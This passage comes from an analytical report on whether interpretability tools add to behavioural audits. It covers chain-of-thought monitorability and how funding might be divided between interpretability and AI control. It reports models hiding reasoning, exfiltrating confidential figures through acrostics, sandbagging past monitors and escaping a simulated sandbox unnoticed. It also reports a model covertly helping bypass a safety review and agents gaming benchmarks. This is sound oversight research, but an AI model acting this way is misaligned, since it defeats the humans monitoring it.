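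Researchers also disagree about whether a tool must explain anything to be useful. Google DeepMind's team says that its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter. It cites the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case where partial understanding was enough, and notes that the best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. A researcher who wants explanations could call this lucky engineering. Part of this disagreement could be tested by giving one group of researchers an explanation of how a probe works and another group only its past scores, then asking both to predict which new datasets the probe will fail on. If the first group does no better, there is little practical reason to insist on explanations.

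### What each side predicts

The table shows what each side's arguments imply about the empirical questions. Few people hold every view in one column. Nanda, for example, defends interpretability but has doubts about whether partial understanding accumulates.

| Claim in dispute | Defenders should expect | Skeptics should expect |
|---|---|---|
| White-box tools catch flaws that strong behavioural audits miss | They catch a worthwhile share, even if behavioural auditors get the same extra time | Better prompting catches nearly all of the same flaws |
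| Results on model organisms carry over to natural flaws | Tools that find planted flaws also find natural ones | Most of the benefit disappears |
| Internal signals survive training | They last if developers keep the checks out of training | They fade even so |
| Behavioural tests and chain-of-thought reading weaken as models improve | They weaken faster than internal tools do | Better tests, monitors and training make up the loss |
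| Partial understanding accumulates | Each model is quicker to explain than the last | Each model needs nearly as much new work |

The numerical thresholds proposed below are suggestions, not figures that either side has committed to.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that had helped in auditing games, where the behaviours are planted, gave no uplift on natural behaviours. But planted and natural behaviours differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that planting was the reason. A better experiment would use the same behaviour in both forms. Researchers would find a natural behaviour in one model, train it into a similar model that lacks it, adjust the training until both models show it equally often, and try every tool on both.

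This would be fairly cheap, because Karvonen and colleagues' system investigates a natural behaviour for about $1 to $2. A thousand investigations would cost at most about $2,000, plus the cost of training the copies. If the tools kept at least half their uplift on the natural versions, skeptics should accept model organisms as a reasonable guide to real audits. If they kept less than a tenth, defenders should stop citing success in auditing games as evidence about natural flaws.

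The experiment would be less informative about deception, because most behaviours that are easy to find this way are not hidden. In one published example, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review because its system prompt told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". This is a serious flaw, but the model did not try to conceal it. Karvonen and colleagues also ran their system on reasoning models and found behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from a visible chain of thought. Internal tools still did not help with these behaviours, though defenders might have expected them to.

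### Whether internal signals last through training

Defenders and skeptics can both accept that training a model directly against an internal monitor may teach it to evade that monitor. They can still disagree about ordinary training, where developers don't reward the model based on its activations but do act on what they find with interpretability tools.

Developers could test this by keeping one internal check sealed, so that its results never influenced any training decision. They would measure what share of known problems it caught before and after a long training run, and compare it with a check they had used freely in training decisions. They would need to confirm separately that the problems were still there, because training might have removed them. If the sealed check kept at least 90% of its catch rate over several model generations, skeptics should give up the claim that internal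 signals inevitably fade. If it lost more than half, defenders should stop describing such checks as a lasting safeguard, even for developers who follow Amodei's advice.

Training might also make internal signals easier to read. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to make the chain of thought more informative about the output that followed. Both activation probes and monitors that read the chain of thought then predicted unsafe behaviour better. The experiment should include a model trained this way, since the effect of training may depend on what developers reward.

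### Whether outputs are becoming harder to monitor

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the readable chain of thought an opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. The danger still seemed fairly distant in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at shaping their reasoning on request. Six months later, OpenAI had a model that was much better at this.

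OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and more able to control what it wrote. OpenAI said this made it important to develop ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

The table gives some of the measurements in the system card.

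| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such an instruction in AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths problems solved half the time without written reasoning, in minutes of human work (AISI) | 3.6 | 30.9 |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor reading the chain of thought, after instructions to hide them (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

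AISI warned that the maths figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. All four measurements also test what Astra can do when researchers instruct it or prevent it from writing, so they don't show how often it hides its reasoning in normal use.

OpenAI also measured monitorability without asking the model to hide anything. A second model reads a transcript and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. The score is

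g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Astra's chain of thought scored lower than Sol's for most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two tests where Astra gave a reason for its answer that seemed independent of the influence the researchers had introduced.

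Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In one test, Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding what it did, not because it was more honest. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Sol used subtle methods such as acrostics, while Astra usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments.

How much the loss matters depends on the kind of misbehaviour. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. Such a monitor also always detected when Astra secretly worked on maths problems that required long reasoning. But when OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of its production monitoring caught almost none of the deliberate errors, even when the models hadn't been told to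 hide them. A deliberate wrong answer looks just like a genuine mistake, so evidence from the models' internals could be especially valuable here.

Later evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) reported that models which predict text better also reason better without writing out their reasoning. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI expects its models' chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as it scales the models up.

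AISI published its own assessment on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, AISI's newer estimate was that Astra could solve, without writing out its reasoning, problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about six minutes for earlier models. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors.

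In another AISI test, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox (a restricted computing environment) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes happened in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version without safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

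Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable, but OpenAI has not explained the result or said how many transcripts the comparison used.

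Some evidence favours the skeptics. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that, among models with up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones depend more consistently on their written steps when a problem needs more steps than they can do internally. These models are far smaller than Astra, and the paper leaves open whether the pattern would reverse in models that could reason at length internally. Anwar and colleagues restored most or all of the monitorability that three model organisms had lost. The Russian business publication Инк reports that, in OpenAI's November study, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

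The effect of architecture on monitorability is also uncertain. Astra reportedly used a looped design, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. After the reports, safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested smaller models on eight tasks and found that monitorability fell with more loops on three and stayed fairly stable on the other five.

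Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem for behavioural tests. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it suspected an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. In a later OpenAI study described by Exame, six models wrote such suspicions in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined.

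All this is good evidence that reading outputs has become less reliable, but it doesn't show that internal tools are better. Researchers could compare the two by running the same tests on each new model with the best text monitor and the best internal monitor available at the time, both set to the same false-alarm rate. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so outsiders could run much of this comparison on open models.

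The tests should include deliberate underperformance, but without an instruction to underperform in the transcript, since a probe might detect only the instruction. If the text monitor's catch rate halved over two generations and the internal monitor's fell by less than a quarter, skeptics should accept that developers need internal monitoring. If both rates fell equally, defenders would lose one of their best arguments. If new training methods restored the text monitor's catch rate, skeptics would be right that developers had an easier remedy.

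Forecasts and commitments on this question are less precise. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post about the system card, gives a "very high" chance that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer be able to do its present job. OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it has not put a number on the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether a future model has crossed it.

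### Whether partial understanding accumulates

Researchers who expect explanations to build on one another disagree with Google DeepMind's team partly about timing. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and especially values work that helps within two to five. Someone who expects advanced AI much later could reasonably wait longer for results.

Researchers could test whether explanations build on one another by giving two teams the same new model, tools and list of unexplained behaviours. Only one team would also receive a library of everything researchers had learned about the previous generation of models, including features, circuits and failed hypotheses. The organisers would measure how long each team took to produce explanations that correctly predicted the results of new experiments. If the library halved that time in two successive generations, skeptics should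 accept that understanding accumulates. If it saved less than a tenth of the time, defenders could still value the individual findings but would have no good reason to expect later work to build on them.

### A trial with matched audit teams

The most important practical question is how often white-box tools catch flaws that a strong behavioural audit missed. AuditBench and similar studies used planted flaws, and Anthropic's audits of Claude had no comparison group. A decisive trial would use natural flaws and compare teams with different access:

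1. Before each release, developers preserve a copy of the model that nobody can alter. They also preserve some earlier versions from training.
2. A skilled team audits every copy by its behaviour, using the full chain of thought, long simulations and the best prompting tools. The models that pass go on to the next stage.
3. The organisers assign three new teams to each model at random. A black-box team continues the behavioural audit. A white-box team examines the model's activations on the transcripts from the first audit, but cannot collect new replies. A combined team can do both.
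4. All three teams have the same number of working hours, the same computing budget and the same deadline.
5. Each team registers up to ten predictions about harmful behaviour, with a probability for each and a description of the evidence that would confirm it. The organisers keep these secret.
6. For the next year, a panel that hasn't seen the predictions looks for serious flaws in every model, using incidents from real use and new tests. The organisers then compare its findings with the predictions.

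Auditors should rotate between the three kinds of team, so that one especially good auditor doesn't make a method look better than it is. The combined team has to divide its time, as real auditors would. The limit on predictions prevents a team from succeeding by listing every possible fault. Models in which the panel finds nothing serious would show how often each team raises false alarms.

The organisers would also have to decide how to count the cost of building tools. Training an NLA for a new model is expensive, but a developer that already has one pays only to use it. The organisers could report results with and without giving the black-box team extra money equal to the cost of building the white-box tools.

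Waiting for flaws to emerge creates a bias against white-box methods. The panel can confirm only flaws that eventually show in behaviour, so if a team finds a real flaw that stays hidden all year, the panel would count it as a false alarm. Longer follow-up would reduce this bias, but nothing would remove it completely. The panel must also examine every model equally, without seeing the predictions, because searching hardest where a white-box team had raised concerns would create the opposite bias.

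A quicker version could use old models whose flaws are already public. The auditors must not have heard of the flaws, which rules out most human experts and any AI investigator whose training data describes them. An AI investigator with an earlier training cutoff could take part, but would be weaker than current ones.

### How many flawed models the trial would need

Suppose 20 models pass the behavioural audit and later turn out to have serious flaws, and the white-box team caught none of them. That sounds like a decisive failure, but a tool that catches 10% of such models would miss all 20 about 12% of the time. If a tool catches none of n models, the 95% upper bound on its true catch rate is

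upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Flawed models, none caught | Highest catch rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A skeptic who wants to show that white-box tools catch almost nothing needs about 300 flawed models. Defenders should be careful with small samples too. If the white-box team caught three of the 20 flawed models, the estimated catch rate would be 15%, but the true rate could be as low as about 4%. The black-box team might also have caught the same three with its extra time.

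The comparison between the combined team and the black-box team avoids that problem, because both get extra time on the same models. Suppose 20% of the flaws are caught only by the combined team and 5% only by the black-box team. The organisers would need about 85 flawed models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Ruling out a small benefit would take many more models. If the teams were equally good, and 5% of the flaws were caught only by each, the organisers would need about 430 to narrow the uncertainty in the difference to three percentage points either way.

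Before the trial, defenders might predict that the combined team would catch at least ten percentage points more of the missed flaws than the black-box team, and skeptics that it would catch less than three points more. If the whole uncertainty range for the difference lay above ten points, skeptics should support white-box audits before major releases. If it lay below three, defenders should stop claiming that white-box tools add much to a strong audit. Any other result should move both sides a little and lead to a larger trial.

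Flawed models that pass a strong audit would be hard to find in these numbers. If 10% of models had a serious flaw and the first audit missed 30% of those, only three models in every 100 would count. The organisers would have to audit about 670 models to get 20 and about 10,000 to get 300. They could instead count separate flaws within each model, but flaws in one model may be easy or hard to find for the same reasons. If each model has m flaws and the results for flaws in the same model have correlation ρ, then n flaws are worth roughly

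n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 flaws spread evenly over 30 models and a correlation of 0.2, the trial would have the information of about 107 independent flaws. A tool that caught none could then have a true catch rate of up to about 2.8%. A trial of that size could confirm or rule out a large benefit, but not show that the tools are useless.

### Who could run it

Developers would have to take part in the trial because only they have the weights, the full chains of thought and the records of internal incidents. They shouldn't run it alone, because they would be judging their own models and, in Anthropic's case, its own tools. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, much of the safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

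Independent evaluators could work inside a developer's company instead. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes this for testing developers' claims about their monitors, including the claim that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment inside the company. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI. This arrangement would also suit an audit trial, since evaluators could run white-box tools without the weights leaving the developer's computers.

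AISI could be a good organiser because it already tests models from several developers before release. Its experience also shows what outside auditors would need. It did not have enough time or access to finish testing Astra as an agent, so it could not say how easily Astra would evade monitors in practice. OpenAI also asked it to temporarily use only OpenAI's models to process full chains of thought. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from the same family may share blind spots.

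For a fair test, the auditors would need the complete chain of thought, permission to record and change activations, a free choice of analysis tools, and several weeks with each model. They would also need the right to publish results that embarrass the developer. The preserved copies should include models that companies use only internally, because some of the most capable may never be released. In a letter to the British prime minister, which Инк reported when it was published in November 2026, AISI's leaders warned that outsiders often can't check whether developers meet their own safety requirements. AISI planned to propose voluntary standards for monitoring, which could include preserving models for later study.

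Universities could start with open-weight models, whose internals anyone can examine. These would be a poor substitute for the most capable systems, but a pilot would show how many serious flaws a year of searching turns up and whether the panel could agree on what counts as one. The organisers would need both answers to choose a realistic size for the full trial.

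## How much alignment research should go to interpretability

Funders and research managers have to decide whom to pay long before anyone could finish a trial of that size. To decide, they need to know what the next researcher or dollar would achieve in interpretability compared with somewhere else, not what interpretability is worth in total.

### Why a valuable field can have too many people

Suppose that 100 researchers work on interpretability and 16 work on AI control, and that the value of each field grows with the square root of its number of researchers, n:

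value of interpretability = 10√n

value of control = 6√n

Interpretability is then worth 100 units in total and control 24. But a 101st interpretability researcher would add about 0.50 units, while a 17th control researcher would add about 0.74, because fewer people have worked on control and more of its best projects are still available. Somebody equally good at both would add more by choosing control, even though interpretability as a whole is worth about four times as much.

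In this example, the best way to divide the 116 people is about 85 to interpretability and 31 to control, which would raise the total value by just over 1%. If the 10 in the formula were a 5, the best division would be about 48 and 68, and the gain would be about 14%. So having slightly too many interpretability researchers would lose little value, but much more would be lost if their number were based on a serious overestimate of what they can achieve.

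A researcher already trained in interpretability may also be less productive after moving to control research. With the original numbers, the move is worthwhile only if that person would be at least two thirds as productive as a typical control researcher.

Returns may not diminish as steadily as they do on a square-root curve. Amodei wrote in 2025 that it was an ideal time to join interpretability because results on circuits had opened up many directions at once. If he was right, newcomers wouldn't have to compete for the same few projects, and the 101st researcher might add almost as much as the 50th.

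### How many people and how much money

The broadest public survey is probably Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It estimates staff in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on a subject count as one. The figure for pragmatic interpretability, which applies tools such as probes and steering to current safety problems, is in the *Pragmatic interpretability* entry on the review's website.

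| Area of research | Methods | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic interpretability | white-box | 30 to 60 |
| Unlearning | both | 10 to 50 |
| Iterative alignment | black-box | more than 500 |

Iterative alignment means adjusting models by training on their outputs, which is the everyday work of most companies' post-training teams. At least eight times as many people work on it as on pragmatic interpretability.

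These estimates are rough. Arb Research used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and says its staff are specialists in almost none of the subjects. The estimate of 30 to 60 also leaves out much of the field, because the review treats attempts to reverse-engineer models as a separate area. Wiblin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that mechanistic interpretability had grown in five years from probably a handful of people to potentially hundreds.

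Wiblin was counting people involved in interpretability, who may spend only part of their time on it. Marks and colleagues' paper on their auditing game, which the review counts as pragmatic interpretability, has 35 authors. They include the heads of Anthropic's teams for scalable alignment, alignment evaluations and stress-testing, who presumably spend most of their time on other things.

Information about money is worse. Arb Research names the funders of unlearning research, including the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (which also paid for the review), but doesn't say how much they gave. It puts Google DeepMind's total spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, which leaves out most of the cost of Gemini and doesn't separate safety from other work. Amodei said that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in interpretability startups, but didn't say how much it was spending.

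*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports paying experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. As a crude estimate, 30 to 60 people working 2,000 hours a year at that rate would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. The real figure is probably higher, because large AI companies may pay more and the estimate excludes computing costs.

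### What people compare interpretability with

Amodei wants more interpretability research and Shlegeris thinks it gets too much emphasis, but they compare it with different things. Amodei, comparing it with AI development as a whole, wrote that interpretability gets less attention than the constant stream of new models, though it is arguably more important. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give it more resources. Shlegeris compares it with other safeguards, above all AI control.

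Amodei and Shlegeris could both be right, because safety research can grow without taking people from any part of it. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, so they have plenty of room to expand. For example, if the number of safety researchers doubled from 100 to 200 and the number in interpretability rose from 40 to 60, interpretability would grow by half, as Amodei wants, while its share of safety research would fall from 40% to 30%, as Shlegeris would presumably prefer.

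Hendrycks wants less mechanistic interpretability and more representation engineering and other safety research. Part of this shift is from one kind of white-box research to another, so a funder who counts probes and steering vectors as interpretability could follow much of his advice without cutting the field's budget.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being "an incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance of a "medium big deal". He didn't want people to massively scale down investment as a result. His reasoning is sound, because a small chance of a huge benefit and a large chance of a moderate one can have the same expected value, but the change does affect which projects look best. Nanda now prefers projects in which interpretability does better than other methods at a real task. In one of his favourites, researchers taught chess grandmasters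 a strategic concept they had found inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. That was not a safety result, and Nanda knows of no other case in which researchers have extracted superhuman knowledge from a model.

Leo Gao's argument for aiming at full understanding implies that some researchers, though not necessarily most, should keep working toward it even when they have no immediate task to improve. His disagreement with Google DeepMind's team is therefore mainly about how many researchers should do this work.

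### The assumptions behind the recommendations

Amodei wants interpretability to speed up because he thinks powerful AI could arrive years before a reliable "MRI for AI". Someone else could accept his dates and conclude that researchers should work on safeguards that will be ready sooner, because even a large increase in staff might not produce the MRI in time. Amodei answers that partial progress still helps, since every advance improves people's ability to diagnose problems. That is a good answer if partly reliable tools are useful, but it supports hiring people to improve audits and monitors more than hiring people to reverse-engineer whole models.

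Shlegeris's preference for control makes most sense if developers will soon be using models they can't trust. Gao's programme needs more time, since its best results so far come from small models that are very expensive to train. Hendrycks's objection depends less on timing, because more research wouldn't reduce a large model to an explanation a person could follow.

Some interpretability researchers can clearly switch to other safety work. Shlegeris led interpretability research at Redwood before he concentrated on control, and Arb Research lists Gao under both reverse engineering and chain-of-thought monitoring. Both are experienced, though, and may adapt more easily than most. Hendrycks's proposal should require less retraining than a move to control would, since people who study circuits already know how to record and change activations.

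It also matters what a recruit would otherwise be doing. Amodei wants neuroscientists to consider interpretability, and notes that academics can do many parts of it without huge computing resources. If a neuroscientist joins, no other safety project loses a researcher. But the trainees Segerie counted in 2023, most of whom had interpretability projects, had already chosen to work on safety and could have joined a different project. His complaint is therefore much stronger against training programmes for safety researchers than against a university that hires from neuroscience.

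Amodei said Anthropic would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers value explanations. His example was mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Nanda also thinks some interpretability startups have a good chance of finding a product. If they are right, companies will pay for part of the field anyway, and a charitable funder's money would do more good in work that has no customers. Gao's programme and independent audits of companies' models may be examples.

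Arb Research also classifies each area by the kind of case it is meant to handle. It puts control and reverse engineering under "worst-case", and most of iterative alignment under "average". It lists several assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. A funder who rejects that assumption should worry that iterative alignment, the best-staffed area, would help least in the most dangerous cases. That is a reason to spend more on both interpretability and control, but not to prefer one over the other.

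On present evidence, the strongest case for adding interpretability researchers is for work that tests existing tools on flaws researchers didn't plant, or that builds monitors needing little compute. Probes have already proved useful, but nobody knows how well the more elaborate tools work on such flaws. The case for developing another general method of breaking activations into features is weaker, because SAEs took years of work and are still hard to use. That judgment would change if chains of thought became unreadable and researchers could still follow the reasoning by examining the model's internals.

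### What automated researchers achieved

All these recommendations assume that research needs people. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, tested how much of it AI agents could do. They chose ten alignment failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, they let a team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to train it out of a small open model:

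1. Other agents survey the published research and write up methods the team might use.
2. Each agent proposes a method. A monitor reads its code and rejects it if, for example, it uses benchmark questions or data from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks and checks that the model's general abilities haven't clearly declined.
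5. The agents share their results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

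The agents succeeded on all ten failures, but their best method closed 82% of the gap for deception and only 26% for sycophancy. For every failure, the top method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and overtook it after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But a human idea could cost up to $1,200, while running all five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960, plus the GPUs. Starting new agents from a human idea didn't improve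 the results.

### Whether the successful methods used internals

Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 24% used activation steering. For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to the "refusal direction", a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request.

The winning method for sycophancy also used steering. The agents steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy, then trained the original to match the copy's outputs. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each ingredient mattered by repeating the search and forbidding the agents to use some of them.

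| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement came from training the model to match a copy of itself, which doesn't require access to activations. Steering probably accounts for much of the last eight points, but the final search also allowed other techniques, and the researchers ran each version only once.

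The winning method for reducing deception drew on earlier research into models' internals, though it used no steering. That research had found that models store facts mainly in one type of component, so the agents trained only the other type, to make the model more honest without losing those facts. The best human proposal for reducing deception also relied on internal evidence. In an earlier experiment, researchers had copied activations from a neutral prompt into a model under pressure to lie, and its resistance rose from 49% to 86%. This suggested that the model still encoded the right belief and only needed training to express it.

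So interpretability contributed in two ways, as a tool during training and as a source of ideas about what to train. Steering requires only a useful direction, so its success supports Hendrycks's preference for working with representations more than it supports the search for circuits. The ideas taken from earlier research support funding basic studies whose uses nobody can predict, as Gao would expect.

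In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. It found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent could create only data, so the result shows how much data alone can raise the score, but not whether methods that use the model's internals would have closed the remaining gap.

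### How automation changes the allocation

If agents can cheaply improve anything that has a reliable score, human researchers should spend more of their time on problems that don't have one. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard for people to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research is an important part of alignment. Even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, their research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers would then be confident in a model that was not aligned.

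In interpretability, agents can test thousands of probes against labelled data, but it is much harder to score whether an NLA has described a model's motive correctly. Automation hasn't yet transformed even the work that is easier to score. The agent that spent a day improving Pando's investigator gained only a point or two, and Claude Fable 5 worked for a night without making the tools any better at predicting natural behaviours.

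Automation also makes independent checks more valuable, because agents are very good at improving whatever people measure. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% on a related benchmark and made results on another worse. In a longer run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the top version scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable one, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Their monitors also caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try to get a luckier score.

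An internal check that the agents never saw could help show whether a model had really improved or had only learned to do well on the benchmarks. This is the strongest reason to think automation increases the value of interpretability. But agents that use steering to train a model might also change the activations the check relies on, so developers would have to confirm that the check still worked.

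A funder who expects AI agents to do most interpretability research within a few years could reasonably postpone some of the work that only needs many attempts, such as tuning probes or labelling features. It would be riskier to postpone building tests with known answers, including model organisms whose flaws resemble natural ones. Without those tests, people would have no good way to tell which of the agents' explanations were true.
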